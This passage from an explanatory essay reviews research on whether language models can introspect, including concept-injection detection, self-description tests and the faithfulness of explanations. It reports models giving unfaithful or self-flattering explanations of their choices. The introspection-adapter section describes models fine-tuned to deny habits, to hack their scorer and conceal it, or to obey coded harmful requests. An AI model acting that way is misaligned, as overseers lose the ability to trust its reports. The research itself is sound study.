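An injection could work by making the model misread its input, as if the word "bread" had appeared in the text. To rule this out, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, injected an unrelated concept over its tokens, and asked it either to name the word it was thinking of or to copy the sentence exactly. To score the named word, a judge picked the closest match from ten words, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. All the models passed both tests on the same sentence much more often than chance, and the Opus 4 models did best. The models could apparently distinguish the text from the injected concept, although the Opus models did much worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

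Another experiment used prefilling, in which a user writes the beginning of a model's reply. Lindsey asked models what word came to mind when they read a sentence, prefilled an arbitrary answer such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to say it or if it was an accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

A model could judge whether a prefilled word was its own choice in two ways. It could reread the conversation and work out what it would probably have written, or it could consult activations from before the reply, which reflect what it was about to write. To test whether it uses these earlier activations, Lindsey injected "bread" into them, and the model then accepted "bread" as its own choice more often. Injecting a random other word, or injecting "bread" after the prefilled reply, did not have this effect. The model could still copy out the sentence it was responding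 to, so the injection had not simply overwritten what it read. But the injection might have made "bread" seem a more natural response to that sentence, which would also lead the model to accept it.

When a model accepted the word, it also made up a reason for having thought of it. In one of Lindsey's two examples, the model confidently gave a plausible reason. In the other, where the word was "bread", it noticed that its reason was odd and withdrew the claim.

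In this experiment, injection worked best at a layer slightly more than halfway through Opus 4.1. Injecting at the layer that worked best in the other tests had no effect. Lindsey infers that models have several narrow mechanisms, each for a particular kind of self-report. He found no evidence of a single mechanism that can inspect any internal state on request.

Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal states. He asked them to copy out a sentence while thinking about a concept, such as aquariums, or while not thinking about it, and measured how closely their activations matched the vector for that concept. The match was closer when he told the model to think about the concept, but it usually remained above the baseline when he told it not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the concept had much the same effect as telling the model to do so. In Opus 4.1, the concept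 faded before the last layer and so had almost no effect on the output. He acknowledges that this kind of control may not require introspection.

### How one model detects an injection

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot study Claude's activations, and Lindsey did not trace the mechanism behind his results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, examines models that anyone can download, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of the model's 62. Gemma reported detecting a concept in about 11% of trials at strength 2 and about 39% at strength 4, with no false alarms.

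These results held up when the researchers changed the prompt. In one version, they falsely told Gemma that they would inject a thought on only 20% of trials and instructed it to be conservative, and it still detected some injections without false alarms. When they asked whether it noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injections, it made fewer detections and more false alarms, much as Lindsey had found. Gemma could also do the task when they swapped the user and assistant roles, though less well. When asked to write a scene in which an AI reports on its own state, it made things up.

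By contrast, Gemma's base version, which has had no post-training, claimed a detection in 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials, so its answers did not indicate whether a concept had been planted.

To find out which part of post-training made the difference, the researchers used OLMo 3.1 32B, which has public versions from each stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce sample answers. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers to the same request. OLMo could tell injection trials from control trials only after preference training. The researchers then took the version from supervised fine-tuning and trained it further in several ways, using 5,000 pairs of answers. The table gives the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, so a negative figure means the model claimed to detect an injection more often when there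 was none.

| Further training for OLMo 3.1 32B | Detections minus false alarms, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None (the released supervised version) | −11.5 |
| Preference training | +14.4 |
| Preference training on the base model, without the supervised stage | +8.4 |
| Supervised training on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Supervised training on the rejected answers | −16.2 |
| Preference training with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

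The preferred answers alone did not help, so the ability seems to come from comparing better and worse answers. Each category of training data produced some ability on its own, and removing any one category did not eliminate it. The researchers do not know why comparing answers about unrelated subjects has this effect.

### The circuit behind a "yes"

To trace the mechanism in Gemma, Macar and colleagues used a transcoder, a tool that breaks a layer's computation into many separate features. Each feature tends to become active for a particular kind of text or situation. They found two groups of features that work one after the other.

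In the later layers, from about layer 45 onwards, features that the researchers call gates push the model towards the answer "No". A gate is most active when there is no injection, and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger in either direction. Gates often correspond to text that precedes or forms part of a negative answer, so "No" is the model's default.

Features in the layers just after the injection respond to the disturbance. The researchers call these evidence carriers. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each becomes more active as the activations move in a direction it is sensitive to. When "granite" is injected, for example, one of the strongest is a feature for geological terms. Others respond to interjections and abrupt changes of tone in ordinary writing. When enough evidence carriers are active, they suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer that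 it detects something.

The researchers tested each step by intervening on it. When they reset the gates in an injection trial to their activity without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from an injection trial into a trial without one, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. Switching off features that push the model towards "Yes" made no meaningful difference, so Gemma detects an injection mainly because the push towards "No" weakens.

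Naming the concept is easier to explain, since adding the vector for "bread" makes the model more likely to write "bread". To measure naming separately from detection, the researchers began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and let it complete the sentence. It named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and resetting the gates lowered this only to 46.2%. Gemma also named concepts more accurately when the vector was injected in a late layer, whereas detection worked best in the middle layers. Detection and identification therefore rely on largely separate mechanisms.

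Macar and colleagues also used Gemma to test a simpler explanation. Perhaps the activations contain one direction that makes the model answer yes, and some concept vectors happen to point along it. If d is that direction, the push that a vector v gives towards yes is the product d · v. Take two concepts, A and B. Since

d · (v_A − v_B) = −d · (v_B − v_A),

the two differences push in opposite directions, and at most one of them can trigger a detection. But among 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma detected fairly often, both differences triggered detections in 23.3% of cases. So one direction is not enough to explain detection, although the researchers found that one direction does account for a substantial part of it.

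They also found that Gemma and other models can detect injections more often than their default answers suggest, so low detection rates are not an upper limit on the ability.

### Detecting an injection without knowing what it was

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's main test on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and expanded the list to 821 concepts. Detection depended heavily on the layer where the concept was planted, and reached 53.9% of coherent replies for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama. Neither model raised a false alarm in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But Qwen correctly named the concept in at most 13.9% of replies, and Llama in at most 12.9%.

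The models often gave the same wrong answer. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of these answers were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, but made up only 21.3% of its wrong answers. Qwen's other wrong answers also tended to be concrete, pleasant words. If detection gave the models some idea of the concept, their wrong answers should resemble it, so an injection of "granite" might lead to "marble" or "mountain". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that models can detect that something has happened without identifying what it was.

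On their account, when a model does name the right concept, this is because the injection makes it more likely to write the word. They tested this by separating detection from naming in three further experiments:

- They filled in the concept as the model's acknowledgement of the instructions, so that it appeared to answer "Bread" where it would normally answer "Ok". For Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.
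- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen still detected it about as often, but wrote the name of the concept much less often when the injection was in a later layer.
- They counted how far into the reply each answer came. Qwen's wrong answers appeared after about 12 words, and its right answers after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Its claim to have detected something often came at the very start.

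The last result fits the idea that Qwen defaults to "apple" unless the injection has had time to push it towards the right word. Macar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying Gemma's internals. Some of Gemma's evidence carriers are specific to a concept, but they all act on the same gates, so its yes-or-no decision depends mostly on whether something has changed.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) found a longer-lasting trace of the concept. They injected a concept into only the first part of a conversation and asked about it in a later turn, so the model had to rely on stored activations. According to Lederman and Mahowald, these activations still contained enough information to pick out the injected concept from a list. They reply that the information may persist without being available to whatever mechanism detects the injection.

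Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show how easily an injection can make a model agree to things. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection when asked about another model as when asked about itself. At other layers, it was much more likely to report one in itself, and they used those layers for their later experiments. But even there, at one setting, an injection led Qwen to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The rate for the question about itself was always higher, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain all of Qwen's reports, but the raw detection rate overstates how much is left to explain.

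### An injected thought or a strange prompt?

In Lindsey's experiment, something unusual happens only on trials with an injection, so a model that detected any irregularity would give the same answers as one that detected changes to its activations. To separate these possibilities, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition. They changed no activations, but began the prompt with a long passage telling the model, for example, that it was obsessed with sushi and that everything it wrote must relate to sushi.

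When the models could report only an injected thought or nothing, they often mistook gaslight trials for injections. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 48.5% of gaslight trials, compared with 10.9% of injection trials and none of the ordinary control trials. This mistake is understandable, because Gemma had no way to answer that the prompt had put sushi into its thoughts.

Singh and colleagues then let the models choose a third answer, that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's replies when they explained the task to it as a conversation.

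| What the researchers did | Llama answered "nothing" | Llama answered "injected thought" | Llama answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When Singh and colleagues injected a concept, Llama named the prompt as the cause almost as often as it named an injection. With a different wording, it mostly chose the injection whatever they had done. Qwen 3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Gemma also failed to tell the conditions apart. The researchers conclude that the models' reports reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They do not claim that the models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach a model to distinguish the conditions.

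The experiment gives good reason to doubt that an answer of "yes" means "someone has changed my activations". It also shows that the models handled the task badly. The prompt contained a passage about being obsessed with sushi, yet Llama answered "nothing" in more than half of these trials. A model that misses such obvious evidence may be failing to follow the instructions, regardless of what it can detect inside itself.

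The choice of layer may also have made the conditions harder to tell apart. For their main results, Singh and colleagues injected concepts into Llama at layer 2 of 80, which their search had found to be the best setting. Activations there are still close to representations of individual words, so an injection might resemble a change to the prompt more than one at a later layer would. The models studied by Lindsey and by Macar and colleagues responded best to injections in the middle layers or later.

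The circuit that Macar and colleagues found partly answers the objection. Gemma's detections come from a chain of computations that begins with the change in its activations, and a general tendency to answer yes can't explain them. But many features in the circuit respond to unusual activity and suppress a default "No", as they would in a detector of irregularities. Some features respond to interjections and abrupt transitions, which suggests that the circuit may share some machinery with the processing of surprising text. The researchers traced the circuit by comparing trials with and without an injection, so their results don't show whether a strange prompt would suppress the same gates. They also warn that injection is a highly artificial situation and that the same mechanism may not support other kinds of self-report.

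### Which states a model can put into words

Detection rates varied greatly by concept. Gemma reported detecting an injection of "trees" 97% of the time at a strength of 4, but never reported detecting "monuments". Macar and colleagues found that the concepts it detected more often tended to have vectors that pushed it more directly towards writing the concept's name. This raises the possibility that a model can report only certain kinds of internal state.

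Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed a way to identify these states without asking the model about them. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how strongly each activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. The name comes from the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For any set of activations, the lens identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it goes on to mention them.

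Gurnee and colleagues argue that these concepts make up a small, privileged part of the model's processing, available for reports, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while most of the rest is automatic. They compare this part to the workspace in global workspace theory, which describes how some of the information in a human brain becomes available to the whole system. In a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the reportable part in a band of layers in the middle of the model.

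This is close to what Humphrey meant when he called the inner eye's picture partial and selective. If Gurnee and colleagues are right, a model might accurately report a concept in the workspace but have no access to a cause that operates outside it. But a lens of this kind finds what a model is ready to write about, which is not necessarily what it recognises as its own state. For example, a model reading a sentence about Paris may be ready to write "Paris" without having detected anything about itself.

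### What detecting a disturbance gives an inner eye

Concept injection rules out two explanations that made the self-prediction results hard to interpret. The text contains no cue to the injection, and a near-copy of the model can't detect it by reading the same conversation, because the concept was not injected into the near-copy's activations. As with the activation alarm, the model's access is privileged only over observers who cannot read its activations. That is enough for Humphrey's argument, since the behaviourist could not look into anyone's head.

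Detecting an injection, however, gives a model very little information about its own behaviour. Suppose Ruth can tell on hormone evenings that something is different but cannot tell hunger from dizziness, and guesses that it is a headache when the doctor presses her. She knows something the lodger does not, but she can't use it to predict whether she will go to the larder, let alone whether Tom will. To do that, she would need to connect the feeling with what usually causes it and with what she does next.

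It is not clear why models have this ability, since nobody injected concepts into them during training. Lindsey supposes it developed for some other purpose. He suggests that models may have learned to report thoughts separately from text because keeping track of what characters are thinking, including what they will report about their own thoughts, helps a model predict human writing. If so, the model's reports about itself grew out of its understanding of other minds, much as Cappelen and Dever suggest.

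The prefilling experiment comes closest to testing for the knowledge Ruth needs, because it checks whether the model can tell if its own state led to what it wrote. When Lindsey planted "bread" in the earlier activations, the model's answer changed to match, as it should if the model was consulting that state. But the planted state had not caused the word, since Lindsey had supplied both, and the model still gave a reason for having chosen the word.

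## Whether models know the reasons for their own choices

Introspection helps predict behaviour only if it reveals what really causes that behaviour. In the prefilling experiment, a model that accepted a planted word as its own also made up a reason for choosing it. Singh and colleagues point out that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour too. If Ruth opens the larder because she is bored but thinks she is hungry, she will wrongly expect Tom to leave it alone when he is bored but has just eaten.

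To check a model's stated reason for a choice, an experimenter needs to know the real one. Some researchers fine-tune a model to have a new motive, without describing the motive, and then ask the model about it. Others change the facts in a question and see whether the model's answer changes as its explanation implies.

### Habits that nobody described to the model

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, without including any descriptions of it, and then asked the models to describe it. A model trained to make risky choices described its approach to choosing between two lotteries as "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Another model, trained on code with security flaws, could report that its code was insecure.

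In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments on smaller open models, along with a third that uses a game called Make Me Say. The model tries to get another player to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying the word itself or revealing its aim. The researchers then ask the model about the word, for instance by asking which of ten listed words it wants the user to say.

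To find out how small a change to the model would produce these self-reports, they compared fine-tuning throughout the model, a minimal change to a single layer, and a steering vector, which is a fixed pattern added to the activations, as in concept injection. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the habit.

| Habit | Fine-tuning throughout | Minimal change to one layer | One steering vector |
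|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The steering vector's success may have a simple explanation. A constant push towards risk makes the model choose the risky lottery, and it may also make the model more likely to write "risk" when someone asks about its preferences. The model could then describe its habit without observing it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the steering result as a sign that an introspective mechanism is at least partly responsible, but the result is equally compatible with the simpler explanation.

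Bozoukov and colleagues also found no sign of a general ability in models to describe themselves; the ability seems specific to each behavior. The vectors for risk-taking and insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and using one in place of the other produced correct self-reports only 10% to 22% of the time.

If so, a habit that appears only in certain circumstances should be harder to report, because a constant push cannot produce it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites supporting evidence that, after narrow fine-tuning, models' self-reports are worse when the behaviour depends on a trigger.

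### Stating the weights behind a choice

A model might come up with "risk-seeking" in several ways, but a set of random numbers is much harder to guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to random numerical preferences and asked the models to state the numbers.

They invented preferences for 100 agents, most of them familiar characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each agent, the researchers drew five random weights ω between −100 and 100, and the agent chose whichever option o had the higher score:

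score(o) = Σ ω_i · o_i, summed over the five attributes i,

where o_i is the option's value on attribute i, rescaled to make attributes comparable. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −60, and doesn't care about the rest. Flat A's ceilings are higher than flat B's by half the possible range, and its floor area is larger by nine tenths of the range. Flat A's advantage is then 80 × 0.5 − 60 × 0.9 = −14, so Macbeth takes flat B. Because the weights were random, an agent was as likely to want a small flat as a large one.

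The models were trained on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in total, and were not given the attribute weights. The researchers then gave them 50 new choices per agent and used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each attribute affected their decisions. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers then gave the models more pairs of options and asked them to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without stating a choice. Each request was in a separate conversation, so the models could not infer the weights from earlier decisions. The researchers averaged ten reports for each agent and compared the averages with the learned weights.

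| Reports compared with the weights the model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, reports from the trained model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before practice in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after practice in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

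The first row is the control. The original models had never seen the agents' choices, so they could rely only on common sense, such as the idea that most people like high ceilings. Their reports were almost unrelated to the weights the trained models used, so common sense cannot explain the trained models' success. Still, a correlation of 0.54 means the trained models' reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

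To give the models practice in reporting their weights, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned them on the correct weights for half of the agents and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Practice also helped with 100 new agents for whom the models had learned no particular preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The researchers note that the highest correlation anyone has found between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80.

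They do not claim that the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning on the choices may also have given the models a disposition to report the right weights without introspecting. Singh and colleagues, discussing the study, likewise distinguish stored self-knowledge from real-time monitoring. A model might produce "ceiling height, 80" from the same stored association that makes it choose high ceilings, just as someone can state her phone number without observing anything.

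For Humphrey's purposes, stored knowledge would be good enough if it were accurate and nobody else could get it as easily. The experiment does not test the second condition. An observer with the 5,000 training choices could estimate the weights by regression, as the researchers did with the models' later choices. For the new agents, the weights probably reflected common opinion about what people want, so a different model might have guessed them about as well. The models were also choosing on behalf of characters, so when GPT-4o gives a high weight to ceiling height, it may be reporting what it has learned about this Macbeth rather than how it makes decisions.

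### Self-descriptions that fit any assistant

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar added comparisons that would show whether a model's self-description is about that model. Their nine tests covered behaviour such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking a company's policy when a customer insists. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without written reasoning.

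They also asked the models the same questions about capable AI agents in general and used other models' answers and behaviour as predictors. The table shows how well each method predicted which situations brought out the behaviour in a given model.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
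| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Its answers also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (correlations of 0.25 and 0.27). When Blandfort and Pawar gave each model a record of its past behaviour, a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, made better predictions from the same record than the model itself did (0.28 against 0.19). They conclude that the models were using a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them.

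The result would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since a model would have nothing specific to itself to know. The models did behave nearly alike on the test of academic knowledge, because they find the same subjects hard. But on the customer-service tests, most of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, and self-reports still had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.08.

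Naming the model as the subject did consistently make the answers more flattering. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models' estimates for themselves averaged 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, estimated that it would never give in to pushback in any academic subject, but it did give in, at rates that varied by subject. Larger models were not significantly better at describing themselves, though the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

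When Binder and colleagues deliberately changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself largely followed. Blandfort and Pawar found that self-prediction training can itself change the behaviour the model is learning to predict. They fine-tuned models on records of how often those models had agreed with various statements, then measured their behaviour again. After training, Qwen 2.5 72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour but only 0.85 with its new behaviour. Llama's behaviour changed most, by about 27 percentage points on average, although its predictions matched the new behaviour better than the old. Checking predictions only against the training records therefore tests what the model knows about an earlier version of itself.

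These results seem to conflict with those of Plunkett and colleagues, but the two studies asked models different questions. Plunkett and colleagues instilled a fixed preference and then asked about each of its components by name. Blandfort and Pawar asked how a tendency that had developed during ordinary training varies between situations. Answering this requires a model to know how a situation will affect it, as well as what it generally does.

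### Can another model follow the description?

A model that cannot estimate rates might still describe its preferences well enough for another model to reproduce its choices. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026), named after programs that print their own source code, tested this with ten models from nine developers. Each model wrote a description of itself, which the researchers put into another model's prompt. They then compared the two models' choices on 110 questions, such as whether a nation should help its own poorest citizens first or send aid wherever the need is greatest.

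Their fidelity score compares how often the two models pick each option. If p_i and q_i are the two models' choice probabilities on question i, then

F = 1 − (1/N) Σ JSD(p_i, q_i), summed over the N questions,

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for completely opposite ones. If one model always picks the first option and the other picks it half the time, that question scores about 0.69.

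A fresh copy of the same model scored 0.979, short of a perfect score because the models' choices vary a little from run to run. Unrelated models scored about 0.89 before they read a description. Reading the other model's 500-word self-description lowered this slightly, to 0.875, and longer descriptions did not help. The models' choices also shifted after they read their own descriptions, and fidelity fell from 0.979 to 0.918. Reading a passage about ocean currents lowered it only to 0.954.

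Other text in the prompt did help. A list of the first model's answers to the same 110 questions raised another model's score to between 0.955 and 0.960. The researchers also gave models an explicit policy, such as one favouring caution and human oversight, and asked them to describe themselves while following it. These descriptions improved another model's fidelity by 0.185, almost as much as the policy itself (0.198). So the models can follow a description of preferences and can write a useful one when the prompt states the preferences, though anyone else who had read the prompt could also write one.

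Babu and colleagues tested whether it matters who writes the description. They gave a model and an outside observer the same record of the model's choices on 90 other questions, had each write a description from it, and tested both descriptions on the model itself. The model's description scored 0.781 and the observer's 0.771, a difference well within the margin of error. Many of the 90 questions had produced unstable answers, so the researchers repeated the comparison with better questions. The scores were then 0.852 and 0.846, again showing no detectable advantage for the model's own description.

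The descriptions that models wrote without any record scored higher, at 0.904. This may only mean that those descriptions disturbed the model's choices less, rather than that it has self-knowledge, because it would have scored 0.979 without any text. Babu and colleagues also caution that a description can be true and still fail to reproduce behaviour. For example, "I value honesty and nuance" may be accurate without settling which of two headlines a model would choose.

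### What a model's explanations reveal

Explaining one decision is easier than describing one's character. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how much such explanations help someone else predict the model's other decisions. It covers 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

In one of the tasks, a model reads a short profile of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then find a similar patient in the same dataset, who differs on at most two features, such as age. A second model has to predict the first model's answer for the new patient. It makes one prediction from the first model's original answer alone and another after also reading the explanation. If the explanation names the features that really mattered, the prediction should improve. The researchers call their measure the normalized simulatability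 gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The NSG divides the gain in accuracy by the room for improvement, which allows a fair comparison between easy and hard cases. If the second model is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. An NSG of 100% would mean that the explanation made every prediction correct, and a negative value would mean that it made the predictions less accurate.

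The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictor models. The explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. Part of the shortfall arises because models sometimes give different answers to the same question, which no explanation could predict. For Qwen3 32B, this inconsistency alone limits the NSG to about 78%, and the model's explanations reached 36%.

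Any sensible explanation might help, even if it doesn't reflect how the model made the decision. To check for this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. The table compares the NSG of the two kinds of explanation.

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
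|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The model's own explanation helped the predictor more than another model's did in every family, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, but the effect is small, since another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. For a predictor that is right 70% of the time without help, a difference of 3 points in NSG amounts to about one extra correct prediction in a hundred.

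Some of the advantage may come from written reasoning, which a model can draw on when it explains itself but another model never sees. The Gemma models don't write out reasoning, and their advantage was the smallest, though still statistically clear. This remaining advantage could come from differences in how models approach the same case. For example, two models might both diagnose heart disease, one because of the patient's age and the other because of chest pain. If each explains how it would approach the case, only the first will mention age, so its explanation will predict the first model's later answers better than the second model's explanation will. A near-copy of the first model might explain those answers just as well, but the researchers compared each model's explanations only with those from other model families.

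*Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage, but in that paper the model itself had to predict the effect of a changed prompt. Here, the model only had to state its criteria, and another model applied them to the next case.

### Explanations that leave out the real cause

In the same experiments, GPT-5.2 gave a reason that clearly did not determine its choice. It had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. That principle favors continuing in both cases, so it cannot explain both choices. The explanation did not mention gender, the only thing that had changed. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

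Each model answered each version only once, so a single pair could reflect chance. But some explanations misled all five predictors, including about 15% of those from the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% of those from the large commercial models in the sample. Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, with an NSG of 6%, and most useful for diabetes diagnosis, with an NSG of 43%.

The data mostly do not show models hiding socially sensitive reasons in particular. When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changing their race, sex or age made little difference. The researchers think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features that mattered to the task.

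Earlier studies of unfaithful explanations mostly tested whether a model would mention a planted hint. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, this method reveals less about newer models because they seldom follow such hints. If a hint doesn't affect the model's answer, the experimenter has no hidden cause to look for.

### Which motives a model can report

A model may also have information about its motives that it does not report unprompted. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of versions of a model, each with a known habit, such as always buying the cheapest home or making errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of weights that can be added to any version, to make each version describe its own habit.

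In tests on three sizes of Qwen3, the models described their habits correctly less than 10% of the time without the adapter. With it, the smallest model succeeded 38% of the time and the largest 77%, on habits that were not in the adapter's training data. The questions were open-ended, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. This may explain why the models did so much worse without the adapter than those of Bozoukov and colleagues, whose questions often included the right answer as one of the options.

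The adapter also worked on models that had learned to deny their habits, producing at least one correct description for 50 of 56 such models. It was less successful with a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The model admitted to 2 of 52 related behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never stated the aim that connected them. In another test, models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code. With the adapter, they often reported that they complied with harmful requests, but they never mentioned the code. Shenoy and colleagues attribute this to the training, in which the names of the codes appeared in the users' messages but never in the models' replies.

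Fine-tuning leaves information about a habit in the model's weights, and further training can help the model describe it. The model can most reliably report a habit that is the same in every situation, especially if the question names it. It can also roughly estimate how much weight it places on a named attribute and partly report the criteria behind a particular answer. It is much worse at reporting which situations trigger a behavior, what overall aim its habits serve, or anything that reflects badly on it.

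The relevance premise therefore holds only for some motives, which limits what a model could do with them. Ruth may know that she values quiet when she chooses a flat, and she can reasonably start from that when guessing what Tom wants. But suppose that when she predicts how she will react to criticism, she is describing how people in general react. Her prediction about Tom might still be right, but the lodger could have made it too.

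## How self-knowledge could help in predicting others

Suppose Ruth knows something about herself that the lodger could not easily find out, such as that criticism makes her stubborn. She still needs a way to use this knowledge to predict Tom. Since the 1980s, philosophers have disagreed about how people do this and whether they understand themselves before they understand others. Their accounts lead to different expectations about how well a language model would predict others after becoming better at predicting itself.

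### Simulating another mind with one's own

According to simulation theory, people predict others by applying their own minds to the other person's situation. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed a modern version in 1986, and Alvin Goldman later became the theory's most prominent defender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997, revised 2017) compares the idea to predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from the specifications and the laws of aerodynamics, or she can build a model and run a simulation. Simulation theorists think people predict one another in the second way, using their own minds as the model. Their opponents, called theory-theorists, think people rely on a body of mostly unconscious rules about minds, which resembles the engineer's calculation.

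Say that Tom wants a curry and believes the takeaway is open until eleven, while Ruth knows that it closed at nine. To simulate him, she imagines wanting a curry and believing the takeaway is open, then uses her own decision-making to work out what she would do. She would go out, so she predicts that Tom will too. If she failed to set aside what she knows, she would predict that he will stay in. Psychologists call this mistake the curse of knowledge. Simulation theorists expect it to be common, because keeping one's own beliefs out of the simulation takes effort.

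Goldman and Gordon disagree about how Ruth gets from the imagined decision to a judgement about Tom. On Goldman's account, she simulates Tom's state, introspects the result to recognise its type, and attributes a state of that type to him. Introspection here is a distinct process that takes the properties of a brain state as input and outputs its type. Gordon leaves this process out. On his account, Ruth imagines being Tom, looks at the world from his position, and reports what she finds. To settle whether Tom believes the takeaway is open, she asks, as Tom, whether it is open. Gordon took this idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who argued that people find out what they believe by thinking about the world. For example, someone who wants to know whether she believes Manchester is bigger than Sheffield thinks about the two cities rather than looking inside herself.

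If Gordon is right, a creature could use its own mind to predict others without observing its own states. It would not need Humphrey's inner eye for this, so Humphrey's argument depends on something closer to Goldman's version of simulation theory.

Both versions depend on the two minds being similar. Daniel Dennett objected that imagining being a suspension bridge in a high wind would draw on his knowledge of physics, and that imagining being another person must likewise draw on a theory of people. Heal and Goldman replied that he needs a theory for the bridge because it is nothing like him, but not for a mind similar to his own. Ruth can run the same kind of process that runs in Tom and use the result to predict him. Heal limited the method to reasoning, where one thought leads intelligibly to another. If Tom has taken a drug, Ruth has to know what such drugs do, because she cannot simulate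 the effects by imagining that she has taken it.

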